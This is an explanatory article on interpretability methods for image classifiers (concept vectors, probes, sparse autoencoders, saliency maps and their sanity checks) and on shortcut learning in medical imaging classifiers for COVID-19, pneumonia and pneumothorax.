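Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann and two co-authors replaced the participants with a computed measure of how similar images look. According to Colin and colleagues' summary of that work, the automatic scores correlated with human ones, and the differences between models came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret.

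Better examples might help people more than better models would. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that both usual kinds of example are biased. If a researcher shows images above some activation threshold, a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them. A feature visualisation avoids the threshold but may look like nothing that occurs in real photographs. Zhou and colleagues instead propose drawing images from the distribution

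q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how probable an image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β controls how strongly the examples favour high activation. Because the formula has no cutoff, a small change in β changes the selection only slightly. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one also stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The mathematics guarantees more representative examples, though not that people will find a name for what they share.

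### Reading concepts from directions

Researchers use probes to find concepts represented by a combination of units. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from the hidden representation of a trained network. A linear probe computes v·h + b from the hidden values h and classifies the concept as present if the result is positive. Training the probe adjusts only the weights v and the bias b, so the network doesn't change.

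A successful probe shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that the later layers use it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore added a test of the network's output, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and trains a linear probe to separate them at one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v. The researcher then calculates how the score s_k of class k would respond to a small step from h along v:

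S = ∇s_k(h) · v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), and for one image of a song sparrow the species score rises by 2 per unit increase in the first hidden value and by 1 per unit increase in the second. Then S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. For another image, the rates are −1 and 0.5, so S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 song sparrow images, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on how large S is, so an image with a barely positive S counts as much as one with a large positive S.

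Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discarded any concept whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots had seemed important for recognising zebras.

In two widely used classifiers, TCAV linked stripes to zebras and red to fire engines, as expected. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons. Kim and colleagues then ran a more demanding test, using networks whose reliance on a concept was roughly known. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on them. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the relative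 reliance on picture and caption varied with how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

TCAV also helped explain the errors of a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For the mildest grade of disease, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would want to tell the network to give this sign less weight.

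These results make TCAV more informative than a probe alone, but its vectors can include more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. A network could be sensitive to this vector because of the suits. Koh and colleagues point out the same problem with any concept read from a network that has already been trained, because it is unclear how to change the hidden values so that only that concept changes.

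The vectors also vary with the example pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from two datasets. Both versions recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. The two versions therefore had little in common, since even random directions in a layer with hundreds of units are nearly perpendicular. One reason may be that the datasets contain concepts in different proportions. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one dataset and 0.5% in the other. A statement such as "the network is sensitive to dogs" may therefore hold for one dataset's vector but not the other's.

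### How well can a probe recover concepts?

Koh and colleagues compared probes on ordinary networks with models trained on concept labels. For the 112 bird attributes, the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time and the concept-trained models 3.1% to 3.4%. Most attributes are absent from any given bird, so a method can keep its error low by often answering "absent". The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of present attributes a method finds with how often it is right when it answers "present". The probes scored 0.77 and the concept-trained models 0.92.

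The bird probes show that the attributes were hard to read from the ordinary network's hidden layers with a weighted sum, not that the network had lost the information. The attribute labels depend only on the species, which the network identified correctly 82.5% of the time, so someone could look up the attributes of the predicted species. Even if half the attributes were wrong for every misidentified bird, the overall error would be 0.5 × 17.5%, or 8.75%, slightly lower than the probe's. The real figure would probably be much lower, because confused species are usually similar.

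The knee X-rays give a better test because each image has its own concept labels. Probes of an ordinary network had a root mean square error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for models trained on the concepts, and their average correlation with the radiologists' gradings was 0.72 instead of 0.84. The ordinary network had learned a good deal about the clinical findings without labels for them, but noticeably less than the models trained on the concepts.

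Ramaswamy and colleagues questioned whether a network could plausibly recognise a class through the concepts in its explanation. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the features of an ImageNet network, and compared their performance with how well scene and bird classifiers recognised their classes. They measured performance by normalised average precision, which summarises how many false alarms accompany correct detections and adjusts for how common each item is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Bau and colleagues' dataset, compared with 37.5% for scenes. For bird attributes it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for species. They examined ten scenes more closely, and each had at least one concept in its explanation that was harder to recognise than the scene. For example, bathrooms scored 43.3%, while toilets scored 39.9%, showers 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%.

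The 2.3% is far below the roughly 90% accuracy of probes largely because the measure treats each attribute as if it were present in only one image in 200. For example, a detector might find 90% of the positive cases and give a false alarm on 10% of the others. Among 1,000 images with 5 positives, it would find 4.5 of them on average and raise 99.5 false alarms, so only about 4% of its detections would be correct. The comparison also somewhat favours classes, because the bird and scene classifiers were built to recognise them, while the concept classifiers had to use features learned for another purpose. However, using features from a scene-trained network made no significant difference to the scene results.

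A network could still combine several poorly recognised concepts into an accurate decision. But the finding is evidence against the simpler explanation that the network first recognises a toilet and a shower and then uses them to classify the room as a bathroom.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any names. It is a small second network that re-expresses a layer's hidden values h as a longer list of features z, with only a few active at a time, and then reconstructs h from them:

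z = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d z + b

Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b and c to make ĥ close to h. Early versions penalized the size of z to keep most features at zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) explains that this penalty also suppresses weak features. The newer top-k version keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

Each column of W_d is a direction in the original layer. In the earlier example of three bird features sharing two units, an ideal sparse autoencoder has one feature for each of the three directions. It turns the hidden values (1, 0) of a bird with only a striped breast into (1, 0, 0). Real sparse autoencoders have many more features. Colin and colleagues turned the 768 hidden values for each image patch into 7,680 features, with at most 38 active at once. A person or a language model then has to interpret each feature, usually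 from the images that activate it most.

There is some encouraging evidence that sparse autoencoders carry over from language models to vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of vision model, including image generators whose output could be steered using those features.

Colin and colleagues tested with people how understandable such features are. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a feature, heat maps of where it was active and a feature visualisation. The participants then either clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be active or described the feature in words. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people and compared six vision transformers:

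| Model | Trained on | Score for clicks (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.433 |

The model of the same size trained on class labels outperformed all four newer models. This counts against the idea that class labels make hidden features hard to understand, and it agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that networks trained without labels had few object detectors. The study used images and classes from ImageNet, which may have favoured models trained to predict such labels.

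Features were also easier to understand in models where they were active in small, well-defined parts of the image (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores). With only six models, the correlation could easily reflect some other difference between them. People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, since DINOv2's features received the highest confidence ratings but the lowest click scores.

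A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may still learn features that are hard to describe in words. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders in 27 combinations of method, vision model and dataset. To test whether a feature had a describable meaning, they divided images into 16 squares and had one model write a caption for each square. A language model read the captions and activations from five images and proposed what the feature stood for. It then predicted the feature's activations in ten other images, using only its proposal and those images' captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a feature that a short description captures perfectly would score 1.

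The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the hidden values, but their average description scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. One that scored 0.02 reproduced 95% of the variation. Other common measures of interpretability did not agree with the description score either, and mostly did not agree with one another. One of these is the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are to each other. A researcher who chose an autoencoder by one measure could therefore get a poor result on another.

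Some of the low description scores may be due to the captions, which leave out visual detail. The captions did carry useful information, because the score fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled them. In a check with 16 people, the automatic scores correlated with human ones at 0.62, but the check covered only two features and 14 images, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) calls for tests against concepts that people have labelled, and notes that the existing bird benchmark with controlled changes of concept was designed for concept bottleneck models.

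Sparse autoencoders have two further problems. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the learned features unstable or fragile, so it is risky to assume that any one set contains the features the network itself uses. A describable feature may also have no influence on the classification. Colin and colleagues chose features by their estimated contribution to a new linear classifier that they trained on top of each model, rather than to the original classifier. Removing a feature from the original classifier and measuring how its predictions change would test its influence directly. Even then, the part of the hidden values that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct could matter, because a small share of the variation may be enough to separate two similar species.

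### Interpretable designs trained on class labels alone

An architecture designed to be interpretable without concept labels can still have features that are hard to interpret. Prototype networks, for example, compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities to score each class. This gives explanations such as "this wing looks like that wing". But the network measures similarity in a hidden representation learned from class labels, so two patches can count as similar for reasons a person wouldn't see. The person also has to guess whether the match is based on colour, shape or texture.

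B-cos networks change the arithmetic inside each layer. An ordinary unit computes w·x, which is large if the input x is large, even when x points in a rather different direction from the weights w. A B-cos unit, with w scaled to length 1, multiplies this by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

output = (w·x) |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, an input of length 1 gives 0.81 when the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the cosine is 0.3. Training therefore has to align the weights with patterns in the images to get a high output. For any one image, the whole network also reduces to a single weighted sum of the input, which can be displayed as a picture. The picture represents the arithmetic for that image exactly, but it does not label the units in between.

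Koh and colleagues tested a third design, the self-explaining neural network, which learns its own intermediate features from class labels, with training that favors diverse features that change smoothly. On the knee X-rays, probes recovered the radiologists' concepts from it with an error of 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and well above the 0.53 of models trained on concept labels. The design did not bring the features closer to radiologists' concepts, though it may have made them easier to understand in some other way.

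## Do heat maps show what the classifier used?

Heat maps relate a network's output directly to regions of the image, so they avoid the problem of naming hidden units. However, some methods produce almost the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Others pass that test but still miss regions that affect the prediction. In a study with 200 people, heat maps did not lead participants to reject a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

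### From gradients to Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map is the input gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as

E(x) = ∂s_k/∂x

where x is the image and s_k is the score of class k. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Take the earlier classifier with one object pixel and one marker pixel, and suppose its score is 0.7x_o + 0.3x_m. The gradient is (0.7, 0.3) for every image, even one without a marker. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives each pixel's contribution instead, which is zero for a missing marker. So on an image without the marker, only the plain gradient would reveal the shortcut. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, and even this isn't guaranteed.

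Input gradients of deep networks look noisy, and several methods are meant to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels.

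Grad-CAM, the most common method in the medical studies below, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It first gives each channel c a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the channel's N positions. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position (i, j) and keeps the positive values:

α_c = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂s_k/∂A_c,ij

M_ij = ReLU(Σ_c α_c A_c,ij)

A_c,ij is the activation of channel c at position (i, j). Suppose a network has two channels with four positions each. To get the score for "song sparrow", it averages each channel, multiplies the averages by 2 and −1, and adds the results. The gradient of the score is 2/4 = 0.5 at each position in the first channel and −1/4 = −0.25 at each position in the second.

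| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.25 × channel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, after the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The map is brightest at the top left. It is blank at the top right, where the evidence counts against a song sparrow, and at the bottom right, where both channels are active but cancel out. Before the ReLU, the four values add up to 2, which is the score (2 × 2 − 1 × 2). The values add up to the score, apart from a constant, in any network that averages its channels and takes a weighted sum of the averages.

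The map is also coarse. Inception-v3's last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, so each cell of the map covers about 37 by 37 pixels of the photograph.

### Scrambling the network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is undone. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

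Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant that multiplies it by Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without needing a trained network.

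With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the maps' signed values before and after randomisation had dropped to about zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline to the multiplication by the image, which copies the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random once three layers had been randomised.

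Whether a saliency method passes a test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed this modified test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two more basic objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test gives better scores when the maps before and after randomisation are less similar, so a meaningless map of pure noise can score very well. Randomising only the top layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When the researchers covered parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect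 on the prediction, guided backpropagation did much better than the input gradient, whereas the randomisation test had ranked them the other way round.

The randomisation test is therefore useful for catching maps that don't depend on the weights, but not for ranking the other maps. The second objection is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same after every layer is randomised, because no trained layer remains to explain the similarity.

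### Removing the highlighted regions

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the regions that a map ranks highest and see how far the network's confidence in its prediction falls. The result depends on how the regions are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and compared seven kinds of map. They removed image patches 5% at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured the area under the resulting confidence curve. A more faithful map gives a smaller area because confidence falls sooner.

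When the researchers replaced patches with black, the maps made for a specific class scored between 0.346 and 0.358, while removing patches in random order scored 0.355. This test barely distinguished a good map from no map, probably because black patches are so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they are. The researchers then excluded patches from the transformer's attention, the step in which patches exchange information. Random order now scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers, both scored 0.336.

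Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed widely. HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, scored only 0.417. A radiologist could not have predicted this from the maps. The study used one network with an accuracy of 57%, so the ranking may not apply to better classifiers. The problem with black patches probably would.

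### Comparing maps with radiologists

Researchers often judge medical heat maps by whether they mark the region that a radiologist would. A 2022 study introduced CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays with findings outlined by radiologists, and used it to compare seven heat map methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark.

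The researchers scored each map by its overlap with the reference outline and by whether its brightest point fell inside the outline, which counted as a hit. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Grad-CAM did worst on small or complex-shaped findings. It had a higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), but it didn't beat their hit rate for any finding.

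Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM on two networks of their own, using 520 findings that radiologists had also located. Grad-CAM's brightest point was in the right place 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer. The radiologists chose the right place 88.8% of the time.

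When a heat map misses the outlined region, either the map is wrong about the network or the network relies on something outside that region, and overlap scores alone can't show which. In the CheXlocalize study, the network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969. (The AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.) But Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device only 35.5% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to follow a thin tube, or the network may recognise patients who have tubes by other signs, such as how they are lying.

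There is some evidence against the vision transformer's heat map. Chapagai and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP, which estimate a region's importance by altering parts of the image. These two methods agreed moderately about how much of the importance lay in the chest, but Grad-CAM agreed with neither. Yet Grad-CAM was among the best methods for the breast MRI transformer, so a method's success on one transformer is a poor guide to its success on another.

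*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) separates the two explanations more clearly by evaluating maps on cases where the marked region has been shown to affect the model's prediction. In these cases, a map that misses the region must be wrong about what the model used. None of the 11 existing methods tested was consistently faithful. Some maps were too diffuse, and others were focused but missed the evidence.

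Ordinary image classifiers may be easier to explain than vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heat maps overlapped the marked finding more than control regions, whether they agreed with radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the model's output. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

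### Do the maps reveal wrong predictions?

Doctors could still use an imperfect map if it looked different when the network was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the American hospital that had supplied their training data, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and checked whether correct positive predictions had more concentrated maps than wrong ones. A measure no better than chance at separating the two would score 0.5.

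At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps scored 0.484, while the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the decision threshold, reached 0.646. In Vietnam, the maps scored 0.618 and confidence 0.685. Adding the maps to an error detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Vietnam it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, but in Vietnam they were associated with fewer.

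In Vietnam, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive predictions were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced the error rate to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3%.

One reason is that the values in a Grad-CAM map of a network like the one in the two-channel example add up to the class score, so the map only spreads a wrong score over the image. Concentration on the chest is also a crude measure, since a map can highlight the wrong lung and still score well. A finer measure might find more. Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test for both networks, which shows that passing the test guarantees little.

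### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Demonstrations of heat maps often feature a shortcut that the researcher already suspects, such as snow behind wolves, but an engineer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated the engineer's situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed that adding the same signal to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time.

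When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the gradient-based maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the same methods also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it as a shortcut. The maps did not reliably reveal reliance on the blurred background.

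On images without the tag, the maps had no tag to highlight. For most methods, the two networks' maps still differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer with a single network has no second map to compare, and a difference between two maps wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants knew about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

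| What participants saw | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heat maps without a warning gave median ratings of 4 to the sound network and 3 to the shortcut network, so they were slightly less willing to recommend the shortcut network but did not reject it. Adding a warning didn't change these medians. Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut network.

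*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. The two positions are compatible, because a calculation can detect traces of a shortcut that a person looking at the explanation would miss.

### A place without a property

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the evidence is. In the two-channel example, channel 1 could respond to streaks or to brown feathers. If its four activations were the same in both cases, the Grad-CAM map would be too. The bright cell at the top left would cover the sparrow's breast either way, but a network that relied on streaks would fail on a bird without them, while one that relied on brown feathers would fail on a bird of another colour. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would have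 to recolour the feathers in one image, remove the streaks in another, and measure the score for each.

The same problem affects the blurred background, where the shortcut is a property of a whole region that would be there anyway. It is worse when the evidence is the absence of something. Poolpol and colleagues show a breast scan without a lesion. The methods highlighted quite different areas of it, and there was no single correct place to mark.

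Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that a heat map highlighting a zebra's stripes also doesn't show whether the network learned the stripes from zebras or from something else. Their method finds the training images whose effect on the weights is most similar to that of the test image, then marks the pixels in those images that the similarity depends on. It exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps had missed. Seeing the marked training images may make it easier to guess what they have in common, but the method still only identifies locations, and a person has to name the property.

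## What goes wrong in medical imaging when the reasons cannot be checked?

Some chest X-ray classifiers with excellent test scores relied on which hospital an image came from, or on signs that the patient was already receiving treatment. Tests at new hospitals exposed some of these shortcuts, but they can't expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Researchers disagree about whether doctors should use a classifier whose reasons nobody can check, and regulators have mostly asked for evidence of performance.

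### How the COVID-19 classifiers learned the wrong thing

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned.

All the positive images came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of 408 images that people had assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers. Of these, 312 showed COVID-19. Over 99.9% of the negative images came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A classifier that recognised only the source of each image would therefore have an AUROC above 0.999 on this dataset (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

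DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. A common remedy is to train a network so that its hidden representation contains no information about the source. Here that would also remove information about the disease, because the source and disease labels are almost the same.

They also built a second dataset that seemed safer, with all images from the Valencia region of Spain. The 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital and the 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the region, over a different period. They tested each network on new images from its own sources and on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

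| Training data | Own sources | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Using images from one region did not solve the problem, because positive and negative cases still came from separate collections.

Simpler networks, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, generalised no better. The drop could also have arisen because the two datasets defined a positive case differently. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. A gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of the disease, with an AUROC of 0.973 on the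 network's own sources and 0.74 on the other dataset.

### Which features the networks used

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that show which side of the body is which), arrows drawn on published images, the image edges and the diaphragm. Heat maps can misrepresent what a model relies on, so DeGrave and colleagues tested these by replacing the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each of 100 images. This changed the model's output more than replacing random pixels did.

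They then trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. This network made the lungs hazier or clearer, and haziness is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on. The test does not measure how much each alteration contributed.

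The researchers tested single features by editing them by hand. In one example, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network still classified it as positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's probability as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's probability as much.

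Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its predicted probability of being positive from about 0.001% to 0.8%. These experiments show that markers and positioning affected the output, but not how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from either.

### Why testing at other hospitals was not enough

An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise either a patient's sex or the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the chest. Both kinds of network achieved AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use either property in a new hospital, and would perform better by doing so if the property was correlated with the disease there too.

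Women made up 35.8% of the positive images from the online collection and 43.5% of the negative American images. In the Spanish data, they made up 43.2% of the positive images and 50.9% of the negative ones. A classifier that guessed from sex alone would get an AUROC of about 0.54 on both datasets. This advantage is small, but in the external test it would be mistaken for skill at detecting COVID-19.

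By contrast, the external test would expose a network that relied on the direction of the X-rays. Front-to-back images, which hospitals often take when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position, made up 58.1% of the Spanish positive images and only 4.7% of the negative ones. A network could reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on the Spanish data from this difference alone. In the other dataset, front-to-back images were less common in the positive source than in the negative one, so applying the rule learned from the Spanish data would give worse results than guessing.

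Patient positioning also differed in similar ways in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, because half of the performance disappeared on outside data and shared shortcuts may explain some of the rest. But they didn't measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed, so the exact share due to genuine signs is unknown.

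The networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors could use laboratory tests. At least one of the published models had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

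The same problem had appeared before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images. On new images from both hospitals together, the network had an AUROC of 0.931. Sorting those images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

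Knowing which hospital an image came from does not help the network detect pneumonia within a single hospital, and there its AUROC was only 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. The combined score of 0.931 therefore overstated its skill at both hospitals. Its performance did not collapse on images from Indiana, which it had never seen in training and where it scored 0.815. The Indiana result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

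Zech and colleagues then tested the cause by changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital, while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, the network's performance improved at the hospitals it was trained on but fell in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the drop in the COVID-19 study, because the researchers changed only the split between hospitals.

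A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens in the corners helped it do this, but covering them wouldn't have hidden which hospital an image came from. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital isn't a reliable solution either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a network could use signs of the department to predict pneumonia.

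### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A shortcut can also come from ordinary medical practice. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*).

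The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall score looked good because 80% of the positive cases had drains. The network did worse on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Reliance on drains is a likely explanation for the gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the network used them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that the labels were also more reliable for treated cases, which would raise the score for that group. An ordinary external test might miss a reliance on drains. As Zech and colleagues had pointed out, a shortcut based on common medical practice may work at many hospitals while making the classifier much less useful.

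### Do medical foundation models still take shortcuts?

Foundation models learn from large collections of images, often with the accompanying radiology reports, and can then be used for many tasks. They can still rely on shortcuts despite the additional data, although it is unclear from recent studies how large the problem is.

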